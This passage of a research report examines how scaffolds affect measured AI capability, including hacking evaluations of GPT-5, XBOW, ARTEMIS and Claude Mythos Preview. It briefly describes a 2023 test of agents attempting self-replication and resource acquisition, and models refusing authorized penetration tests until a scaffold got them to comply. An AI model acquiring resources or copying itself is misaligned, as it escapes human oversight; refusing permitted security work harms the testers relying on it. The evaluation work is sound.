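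On the other reading, the gap measures the provider's engineering. TNW argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. Astra did far better in the Adapter with its reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard scaffold with maximum reasoning. Deciding what to remember is also arguably part of the ability the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. Chollet also concedes that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings.

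The first reading is more convincing as an account of what the weights can do. The Adapter brings back the model's own earlier thoughts and a condensed record of its play, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it adds skill from elsewhere. The 99.9% score is therefore a lower bound on Astra's latent capability on these games. The second reading is more useful to a buyer or regulator who wants to know how the model will perform in a particular product, because it may score closer to 62.7% with a scaffold that discards its reasoning.

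Neither reading cleanly separates the effects of training and scaffolding, because OpenAI trained the model to work with the features that the Adapter switches on. The published scores also don't show how much each of the two features contributed. In the runs with reasoning set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting really stops the model from thinking before it moves, there would be little hidden reasoning to preserve, and the rise would have to come mostly from keeping a fuller record of play.

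A larger jump comes from a much more elaborate scaffold. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's model scores 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. NVIDIA reports that Opus 5, running in its AVO system, completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%. AVO combines memory, a supervisor and a loop for recovering from mistakes. NVIDIA developed it to speed up chip software before connecting it to the games.

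NVIDIA warns against subtracting one number from the other, because its run used a different reasoning setting and evaluation set-up. NVIDIA also used only the public games, which anyone can study in advance, and took several interface ideas from VISTA, a scaffold for the same benchmark. The result comes from a company promoting its own research, but it is good evidence that 30% was far below what Opus 5's weights could reach on puzzles of this kind.

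### Evidence from hazardous tasks

All of these scores come from ordinary work such as programming, mathematics and puzzle games. Similar measurements on dangerous tasks are scarcer, and the early examples in the survey by Davidson and colleagues are demonstrations without a baseline. In one, researchers connected several instances of GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and a robot that handles liquids. When briefly asked to make ibuprofen, the system could look up a method, write code for the robot and detect failures in that code. Ibuprofen is harmless, but Davidson and colleagues cite the system as an example of how an enhancement could create a capability in a dangerous field.

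Another early test gave the opposite result. Researchers built four agents to see whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. The agents generally managed the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files, but none could do harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. These scaffolds did not make up for what the models of 2023 lacked, although a better scaffold might have.

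Cheap additions might push a model over a dangerous threshold after its release, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer. Developers would apply protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider hazardous, leaving room for improvements not yet made.

TNW reports that run-time settings changed a model's hacking score. After publishing its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI revised the ExploitBench score listed for the older Sol from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell to Sol's customers.

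The most direct comparison of low and high elicitation on a hazardous skill comes from Pimpale and colleagues, who also ran their 17 models on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Using data from early 2025, they forecast that scores in January 2026 would be 55% with the simple scaffold and 66% with the best ones. That gap is 11 points, compared with 33 for software repair. They think it is smaller because far fewer people had tried to get high scores on Cybench. If they are right, it should widen as more people build scaffolds for hacking. But a simple scaffold may already bring out most of what a model can do at hacking, in which case hacking ability would depend more on the weights than software repair does.

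## Can a good scaffold make up for a weaker model?

An attacker who cannot get the strongest model may still be able to download a weaker one and build better software around it. The safety gained by restricting access to the strongest weights therefore depends partly on whether a scaffold can close the gap between models. The controlled evidence comes from harmless tasks, and the studies disagree about which models gain most from scaffolding.

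### Three scaffolds and five models

Starace, an independent researcher, compared scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds. The study used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next level up. Five models attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
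- Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles. The planner lists the next steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater checks the answer and can send it back for more work.
- Planner-then-Executor has the model write a complete plan without using any tools. The model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out.

Starace finished 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs. Of the rest, 314 failed because Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that the company's published software library could not read. All 314 used Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. The table leaves out those runs and shows the percentage of Level 2 questions that each model answered correctly.

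| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The Level 1 results for the Claude models fit this prediction. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest of the three, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so Opus depended on its scaffold at least as much as Haiku did. Starace therefore rejected the prediction.

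The study offers two explanations for the change between levels, but its data cannot distinguish between them. A poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability on hard tasks. Or Opus may have had little room to improve on the easy questions, where it already scored 83% with ReAct.

Another problem is that the 28-point gap for Opus between ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater combines the effect of the tools with the effect of the scaffold's structure. Starace took the ReAct scaffold unchanged from a public collection of tests. It had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor.

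The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, which makes them a cleaner comparison. On Level 2, switching between them changed the score by 26 points for Haiku, 4 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, which is the order Starace originally predicted. Gemini fits the pattern less well, because it was one of the strongest models in the study and its score changed by 11 points. Still, most of the evidence against the prediction comes from comparisons between scaffolds with unequal tools.

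The Opus gap also depends on how one treats the defective runs. It is 28 points if they are left out and 14 if they count as failures. Leaving them out assumes that Opus would have done as well on those runs as on the others, which may be too generous if the defect was more common on questions that need a lot of web research.

Starace had planned to let the models reason at length before answering, but turned this off because the costs were unpredictable. A model that already plans while reasoning might gain less from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the gaps could be smaller in ordinary use. The answers to these GAIA questions are also public, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Starace did not run a planned check on GAIA's private questions, and the study is one person's work on one benchmark.

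In the table, a good scaffold made up for one step down in model strength, but only when the stronger model had a bad scaffold. Sonnet in its best scaffold beat Opus in its worst by almost 19 points, and by 6 points when the defective runs counted as failures. Haiku in its best scaffold still trailed Opus in its worst. When Opus had a planning scaffold too, it led Sonnet by 9 to 11 points.

### Scaffolds written by stronger models

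Starace's scaffolds were general-purpose. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois found that scaffolds made for a particular kind of task can produce much larger gains. They had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones and tested the results on four sets of questions about what people in a story believe or want. In the classic example, Anna leaves a key in a drawer, Ben moves it while she is out, and the reader has to say where Anna will look.

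The stronger model, which they call the builder, received 195 questions with their answers and a way to call the weaker target model. It wrote a scaffold, tested it on those questions and revised it, typically over about five rounds of tests. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions, nearly all new to the builder. They did this 72 times with different builders, coding environments and target models.

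GPT-5.4-mini was the weaker model in 57 of the runs. With a plain prompt, it averaged 48.8% across the four sets. Every scaffold improved on that, with an average score of 76.3%, and the best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% with the plain prompt, so the small model with a good scaffold beat the larger one without a scaffold. As with Sonnet and Opus, the comparison is uneven because nobody wrote a scaffold for the full-size GPT-5.4.

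The other 15 runs used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76.1%. The same five builders raised its score by 11 points on average, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini. In 9 of 20 comparisons, Gemini scored lower on one of the question sets with a scaffold than with the plain prompt, usually on a set where it had already done well. This never happened with GPT-5.4-mini.

The researchers conclude that the gain depends on how much room the model has left to improve. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that starts at 76% cannot gain more than 24 points. The stronger model gained fewer points, but the two gains are much closer when measured as a share of each model's errors. The scaffolds removed about 51% of GPT-5.4-mini's errors and 46% of Gemini's.

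### Whose ability is in the scaffold?

The researchers describe the builder as a "compiler of task competence". It works out once how to solve a type of question and writes the method as code, which a cheaper model can then reuse any number of times. On this view, the scaffold stores some of the builder's ability.

The data support this. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the scaffolds, the average score rose from 71.1% at its lowest reasoning setting to 85.6% at its highest, with the target model unchanged. In the best run, the scaffold's own code and rules answered 86% of the questions directly. In another run, a scaffold by Opus 4.7 answered almost every question that way and scored 87.9%. GPT-5.4-mini's weights contributed almost nothing to that result, so any other model in the same scaffold would have scored about the same.

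The researchers also say that scaffolds recover ability the target model has but fails to use. This may be true of the parts of a scaffold that clarify the question or make the model answer in the right format, but it cannot be true of questions the model never sees.

The capability ceiling set by a model's weights depends on who may write the scaffold. GPT-5.4-mini reached 76.2% with the best of six scaffolds it wrote for itself and 93.9% with one that people had designed for this kind of reasoning. The latent capability of the same weights is therefore at least 76% if only the model's own scaffolds count, at least 91% if GPT-5.5 may write them, and at least 94% if human experts may. The ceiling that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume would not account for help from GPT-5.5 or human experts.

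Code can only take over work that someone knows how to write down as a procedure. In one of the four question sets, the questions often state whether a character saw something change, and all six scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Another set has questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks. On these, the eight best scaffolds averaged 99.9% at the simplest level and 70.0% when the beliefs were nested four deep. A builder also needs examples with known answers to test the scaffold against. Some hazardous work is repetitive enough to meet these conditions, but how far this lets small models find security bugs is disputed.

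*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the scaffold makes every decision that matters. In its test, an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service that sometimes fails and also returns duplicates and misleading summary rows. The original scaffold by itself retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

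The scoring was also faulty because it checked the submission's format, not its data. Correcting it did not separate the models, since they had all submitted identical files. Differences appeared only when Zhang and colleagues made the models do the work themselves and also graded the data. Claude Fable 5 then scored 0.974 out of 1, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero. Some of the low scores may reflect trouble writing out the long list of records, which the scaffold had previously done. So a scaffold can make up completely for a weak model if ordinary software can do the job.

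This helps to explain why Starace's results look so different. The GAIA scaffolds only organised the model's work and gave it no method for answering the questions, so it still had to find the right information and make sense of it. A plan is of little use to a model that writes a bad one or cannot follow it, and Haiku did worse with Planner-then-Executor than with plain ReAct. The theory-of-mind scaffolds replaced much of the model's work with code, which helps most where the model is worst. The baselines also differed, as Starace compared three working scaffolds with each other, while the Salesforce team compared each scaffold with a single plain prompt.

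### A battery simulation

*Battery-Sim-Agent* (Chen, Gui et al., 2026) varied the model and the scaffold separately on one task. To simulate a battery, engineers need values that are hard to measure, such as how porous its electrodes are. The agent guesses these values, runs the simulator, compares the result with data from the target battery and adjusts its guess. Its scaffold provides a detailed comparison after each round, rules of thumb about batteries, and a record of the agent's earlier attempts and their results.

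The model comparison used three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 in the complete scaffold. The next test kept the largest model and removed parts of the scaffold one at a time. The error is the average percentage difference between the simulated and target curves, so lower is better.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Scaffold | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Complete | 30.1% |
| 14 | Complete | 4.0% |
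| 32 | Complete | 3.3% |
| 32 | No rules of thumb | 5.4% |
| 32 | Feedback reduced to a single number | 6.6% |
| 32 | No record of earlier rounds | 32.9% |

With the complete scaffold, a model less than half the size of the largest did almost as well, but the 7-billion-parameter model did not. Memory mattered about as much as size, because the largest model did slightly worse without a record of its earlier guesses to learn from than the smallest model did with one.

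Chen and colleagues did not test the two smaller models without the record, so we can't tell from their results whether weaker models depend on it more. The comparison also covers only eight cases from one battery type, with 15 rounds for each. With so few cases, a single 200% error adds 25 points to the average. Errors that large do occur in this kind of work. When the agent ran on OpenAI's o3 model in the main experiment, its errors on the same battery type averaged 12.6% with a standard deviation of 24.5 points, so a few bad failures accounted for much of the average. The difference between 3.3% and 4.0% is probably noise, and the differences between 4% and 30% could come from one or two cases.

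The scaffold's detailed feedback seems to help only a system that can interpret it, which here meant a large enough model. When Chen and colleagues gave the feedback to a conventional search algorithm with no language model, the algorithm's error rose from 1.0% to 3.7% on one case.

### Does the ranking of models survive a change of scaffold?

If scaffolds changed every model's score by a similar amount, a stronger model would stay ahead whatever scaffolds people built. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a result that seems consistent with this. Across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, scores were hard to predict when the scaffold changed, but rankings remained predictable.

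The result is narrower than it sounds because Ndzomga was looking for a way to make testing cheaper, and asked whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks would rank agents (models together with their scaffolds) in the same order as the full set. In one check, Ndzomga chose the tasks using agents from all scaffolds but one, then used those tasks to rank the agents with the remaining scaffold. The subset put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predicted scores accounted for 65% of the variation in actual scores, compared with 90% in the easiest check.

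This shows that a well-chosen set of tasks can still separate good agents from bad ones when the scaffold is new, but not that the best model in one scaffold will be the best in another. Seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each. The scaffold may not be the main reason the scores became harder to predict, because the figure fell further, to 54%, when Ndzomga held back a random fifth of the agents regardless of scaffold.

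GAIA is a more direct test, and on Level 2 a different model came first in each of Starace's three scaffolds: GPT-5.5 in ReAct, Opus in Planner-Actor-Rater and Gemini in Planner-then-Executor. Sonnet was fourth and Haiku last in all three. Between any two scaffolds, eight of the ten pairs of models kept their order, and the two pairs that switched were always among the top three models. If the defective runs count as failures, the models rank in the same order in ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater.

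Other tests give less stable rankings, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found on some benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues ran the customer-service benchmark τ-bench in its four standard scaffolds. The choice of scaffold changed one model's score by up to 0.267 out of 1 and also changed the order of the models, but they used only 15 tasks for each combination of model and scaffold, so these changes could be due to chance. Large differences between models seem to persist across scaffolds more often than small ones, so it is risky to infer from a narrow lead in one scaffold that a model is the most capable or the most dangerous.

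### How little scaffolding is enough?

Evidence from software repair suggests that a strong model may need very little scaffolding. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent systems, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code. It runs a loop, lets the model type commands on a computer, keeps the full session history, and stops at a set limit on cost or steps. Its developers report results on SWE-bench Verified in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger.

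Barbaste and colleagues did not run the benchmark themselves, and they warn that the reported figures come from different models and dates. A minimal scaffold may match an elaborate one largely because it uses a newer model. The comparison can show that a simple scaffold is enough for a high score, but it doesn't rule out gains from a better one.

This seems to contradict the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved nearly twice as many of the same problems with the best scaffold as with a simple one. Developers have since trained their models much more on long tasks with tools, so newer models may have learned to do some of what the older scaffolds did, such as finding the bug before editing the code and writing a test to check the fix. If so, elaborate scaffolds would now help less on familiar work but as much as before on unfamiliar work. That would fit the large gaps on ARC-AGI-3, where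 the player has to discover the rules.

Barbaste and colleagues also describe a result suggesting that additions to a scaffold still help. Lin and colleagues built a system that revises an agent's scaffold automatically. It started from a scaffold that offered only a command line, much like mini-SWE-agent, and ended with one that scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The improvement came from new tools, long-term memory and the code that runs between the model's steps, not from changes to the instructions alone. The finished scaffold also worked with models from other families.

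Even the 100-line scaffold includes the part that mattered most in the battery experiment. It keeps a full record of everything the model has done and lets the model write and run any program it needs. A strong model can use that freedom to make its own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A weaker model may need someone else to make them, so an attacker with the strongest weights might need only a few lines of code, where an attacker with an older open-weight model would have to do much more engineering. None of these studies tests this directly by running strong and weak models on the same hazardous task in both a minimal scaffold and the best one available.

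## Did early tests understate GPT-5's hacking ability?

Project Naptime, an early experiment at Google, ran stronger and weaker models on the same hacking tasks, with and without a good scaffold. Those models are long out of date, but a similar question about the roles of model and scaffold arose over GPT-5 in August 2025. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 was no better at hacking than its predecessor, while a security company reported that its product performed roughly twice as well with GPT-5.

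### Project Naptime, 2024

Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, tested whether models could find and trigger memory errors in small programs, among other skills. A model received a program's source code and had to reply with an input that triggered the error. It could not write out any reasoning or run the program. No model did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

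Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the tests were unrealistically hard, because human researchers find flaws by forming, testing and revising guesses. Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, write short programs and watch the target program run. Ordinary software then checked whether the attempt had worked. Naptime also made several independent attempts at each problem, because models were bad at pursuing more than one idea within a single attempt.

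Glazunov and Brand reported that the top score on the buffer overflow tests, one of two groups of tests they used, rose from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00. But the 0.05 comes from one attempt per problem, while the 1.00 comes from the best of up to 20 attempts. They also ran Meta's original prompt themselves, so the table can compare scores from equal numbers of attempts.

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
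|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The two stronger models still gained a great deal. With the original prompt, they never fully solved a problem, and their points came from inputs that happened to be the right length, which earned half marks. However, Naptime used more computing per attempt, since each attempt could run to 16 steps instead of a single reply.

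GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suggest that smaller models lack the ability needed to use its tools together reliably. But their prompt kept Meta's wording, which never mentioned a vulnerability. When they added a sentence telling the model to find one and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 with 20 attempts. So even the original Naptime test had understated what the trained model could do.

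In the other group of tests, the model had to make a program crash. The reported score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but the gain was much smaller in a fair comparison. Some problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended, and Glazunov and Brand had added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably. With the easy solution removed and the same detector in both conditions, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts was 0.32 with the original prompt and 0.55 with Naptime. With one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly worse with Naptime than with the original prompt.

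Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Big Sleep, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. The team failed to find it again with 150 processor-hours of fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for a particular target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

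Google later claimed, in *A summer of security*, that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* noted that the company refused to explain how. By July 2026, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), Big Sleep and a related tool were checking changes to the Chrome browser's code every 24 hours. A newer scaffold built around Gemini had found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. These finds show that the models and scaffolds work together, but Google did not publish what the same models would have found without the scaffolds.

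### OpenAI's assessment

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI tested hacking in two ways. The first was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges, from high-school to professional level. The model worked on a Linux computer with common hacking tools and a scaffold that let it run commands. It attempted each challenge 16 times, and OpenAI reported pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

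GPT-5 did about as well as o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. On the professional-level challenges, o3 had the highest score of any model tested.

The second kind of test used five simulated networks, where the model had to chain several steps to reach a goal. In 30 attempts at each network, GPT-5 solved none unaided. When OpenAI supplied a rough plan, GPT-5 occasionally solved two of the easier networks, slightly more often than o3. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not meet its threshold for high cyber risk, but warned that the results were likely lower bounds because more scaffolding or better elicitation could raise performance substantially.

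Some of OpenAI's own results suggest the warning was justified. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, did better on the networks than GPT-5. It solved one of them twice without help, and with hints it was the first model to solve a harder one that simulated an online shop. OpenAI thinks this is probably because GPT-5 typically produced shorter runs. If so, the test partly measured how long each model kept working, which a scaffold can change by restarting an agent or sending it back to look again.

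Outside testers also saw more improvement than OpenAI did. The system card includes results from Pattern Labs, a security firm that gave GPT-5 up to 50 turns on each of its own challenges and used techniques meant to elicit its best performance. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It solved several that o3 had failed, and did better on those that both could solve. Pattern Labs still judged that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. The firm, now called Irregular, later described GPT-5 as smarter than earlier models but unreliable, because it sometimes found the right approach but didn't pursue it.

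### XBOW's comparison

XBOW sells an automated penetration tester, a system that attacks a customer's website with permission and reports the weaknesses it finds. About a week after GPT-5's release, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) described the results of putting the model into the company's existing system.

The previous version used two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ziegler (2025) explains in *Agents Built From Alloys* that the software picked one of the two at random for each step and put both models' messages into a single conversation, so each model treated the other's work as its own. On a benchmark of contest-style tasks with an 80-step limit, the mixture solved about 55%, more than either model alone. With two separate attempts at each task, it solved 68.8%.

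Replacing the mixture with GPT-5 raised the score on XBOW's internal benchmark from 55% to 79% and cut the median number of steps to a working exploit from 24 to 17. In a test on real websites whose owners had invited such attacks, the GPT-5 version broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time. The "doubling" in the title refers to this result, since the benchmark score rose by less than half.

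XBOW also checked how much of each version's work the other could reproduce. One run with GPT-5 found 70% of the vulnerabilities that the older mixture of models had found, while one run with the mixture found only 23% of GPT-5's. This suggests that GPT-5 found many flaws that the mixture would usually miss, though it did not completely replace the older models. XBOW normally makes several runs against a customer's site, which would narrow these gaps.

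The GPT-5 version produced no false alarms in one category of flaw, compared with 18% for the previous version. In another category, it sometimes fooled the software XBOW uses to confirm exploits. De Moor and Ziegler do not say how many targets or vulnerabilities are behind most of their percentages. XBOW also benefits commercially if readers conclude that a model needs a platform like its own. No outside group appears to have repeated the comparison.

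### What XBOW changed and what it kept

XBOW kept its scaffold almost entirely fixed and changed the model, so the rise from 55% to 79% and the near doubling on real websites measure the effect of new weights within that scaffold. De Moor and Ziegler argue from this result that their platform "unlocked" abilities that GPT-5 did not show by itself. To measure what the scaffold added, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks in a plain one.

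The conflict with OpenAI's result is also less direct than it looks, because the two companies compared GPT-5 with different models. OpenAI found GPT-5 about level with o3, while XBOW found it far better than a mixture of Claude and Gemini. Both could be true if o3 was also much better than the mixture, but De Moor and Ziegler's post suggests that it was not. They call the mixture their best-performing engine before GPT-5 and say they "didn't get much joy out of o3", although they give no score for o3. If o3 did perform poorly in XBOW's scaffold, then the scaffold revealed a large difference between two models that performed about equally in OpenAI's tests.

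They offer a plausible explanation. Searching a website for flaws requires a lot of exploring, and early reasoning models tended to theorise instead. In one run, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, thought for several minutes before sending any requests to the site, then wrote an elaborate attack based on wrong assumptions. GPT-5 wrote long, correct sequences of commands that gathered information and began the next step based on the results. A scaffold that gives a model good tools and many chances to use them would reward this skill more than a short puzzle would. This is an interaction between model and scaffold, like the one in the invented scores earlier.

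The tasks also differed. OpenAI's challenges included code-breaking and the analysis of compiled programs, while XBOW tests websites. The scoring could also have hidden an improvement. Suppose an old model solves a challenge on 20% of attempts and a new one on 40%. With one attempt each, the new model is twice as likely to succeed. Under pass@12, which gives each model 12 attempts, the old model succeeds at least once 93% of the time and the new one 99.8% of the time, so the difference almost disappears. De Moor and Ziegler stress that GPT-5 found vulnerabilities more consistently, and pass@12 is poorly suited to detecting that gain.

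Pattern Labs' results are the best evidence that OpenAI's own tests understated the improvement, because Pattern Labs compared GPT-5 directly with o3. XBOW's figures show that GPT-5 was very useful to a company with a well-developed scaffold, but not how much OpenAI missed. XBOW could make this clearer by publishing o3's score on the same internal benchmark.

XBOW has also published a different set of tasks, consisting of 104 web challenges. *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) reports that a scaffold called MAPTA solved 76.9% of them with GPT-5, and *AWE* (2026) reports 51.9% for another scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4. The gap is close to XBOW's own, but this is not a clean replication because the scaffold changed along with the model, and MAPTA took more than three times as long per challenge. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) points out that results like MAPTA's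 cannot be attributed to the scaffold without running a plain agent on the same model.

### GPT-5 in other scaffolds

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 with different scaffolds, which XBOW did not do. They used a real university network of about 8,000 computers that ten human professionals also tested. Their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, has a supervisor that assigns work to other agents and a separate step that checks each finding. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent, and CyAgent is a simpler scaffold for security tests. The score adds up the severity and technical difficulty of each vulnerability. The last column shows results on Cybench, the benchmark of contest challenges that Pimpale and colleagues used.

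| Scaffold | Model | Score on the real network | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Mixture of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models | 95.2 | Not reported |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 | Not reported |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 | 45.9% |

On the real network, GPT-5 scored almost three times as high with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of contest challenges, its scores with the two scaffolds were nearly equal, and Lin and colleagues attribute the small difference to chance. They argue that ARTEMIS adds planning and organisation, not security knowledge, so it helps on a large network but not on a short puzzle. A developer that tested only on contest challenges would therefore have missed the scaffold's effect.

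The scaffolds also ran for very different lengths of time. Lin and colleagues counted the first 10 hours of ARTEMIS's work, while Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours. Their percentages imply that GPT-5 made about six valid findings in ARTEMIS and four in each of the other two scaffolds, so one or two more could change the scores considerably.

Changing the models inside ARTEMIS had a larger effect than changing the scaffold around GPT-5, and in the opposite direction from XBOW's result. The mixture of older models, which included both models from XBOW's earlier system, beat GPT-5 by 42 points. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few findings, but the result is a reason not to assume that GPT-5's advantage in XBOW's system would carry over to every other scaffold.

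GPT-5 could also do well with little scaffolding. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered it in three live hacking contests using only ChatGPT or Codex. With ChatGPT, they pasted in each challenge with a short, general instruction and passed back the error message if the answer failed. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 teams in the hardest contest and in roughly the top tenth in the other two. The organisers had written the challenges for these events, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

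This complicates XBOW's account, because a chat window and a person copying text were enough to bring out considerable skill. But the three solutions that Reworr and colleagues analysed in detail came from GPT-5 Pro, which uses more run-time compute than GPT-5. The team did not enter o3, so the contests cannot show whether OpenAI was wrong to rate GPT-5 and o3 about equal.

A scaffold can also determine whether a model attempts a task. On the university network, MAPTA and Anthropic's Claude Code scored zero because their models refused the task, but ARTEMIS got the same models to do it. Refusals have since become a larger problem for testers. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of a hard version of Cybench, while Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused every challenge before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about nine in ten challenges and scored 9.4%. These two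 low scores are weak evidence of how well either model can hack.

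## How much of AI bug-finding depends on the model?

Breaking into a website takes both vulnerability discovery and exploit development, so the GPT-5 results can't show which of the two a scaffold improves. The two skills need to be assessed separately because they are different kinds of work. In discovery, any flaw will do, so a thousand agents can each search a different file, and a cheap model that reads every file might find more than a strong one that reads only a few. Exploit development starts from one particular flaw and has to get past every defence in the way, so one failed step can waste all the earlier ones.

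The two skills also create different risks. A software company's published fix shows where the flaw was. An attacker who can turn that into an exploit can break into any computer whose owner has not installed the update, without discovering a flaw themselves. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, say that a large share of real-world harm comes from such publicly known flaws.

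### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company gave access only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers as part of Project Glasswing, its effort to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers have similar models.

Carlini and colleagues report that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another for 17 years in FreeBSD, a related system. The researchers withheld most of the details because more than 99% of the flaws had not been fixed, so outsiders could check only a few examples.

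Their scaffold was simple:

1. The model ranks the files in a project by how likely each is to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Separate agents each take one file, starting with the most promising. Every agent works on an isolated computer that holds the source code and a running copy of the program. Its prompt is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a security flaw.
3. The agent reads the code, forms a guess and tests it on the running program. It either reports a flaw, with a demonstration, or says that it found none.
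4. Another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

The team's own additions to the scaffold were simple, but its loop and tools came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The scaffold also gave the agents reliable feedback, because the main targets were memory errors, which an ordinary checking program can detect with almost no false alarms.

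The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. For FreeBSD, the team used the same scaffold and also asked for exploits. After several hours, with no human help beyond the initial request, the model had found the flaw and written an attack that gave complete control of a server. Several thousand scans of Linux produced no working attack that could be launched from another computer, but the model wrote exploits that required an existing account on the machine.

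Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If so, a developer could not easily leave the skill out, because the same training would produce the ability both to repair a flaw and to exploit it. Outsiders cannot check the claim, and "explicitly" does not rule out training on tasks that use closely related skills, such as debugging.

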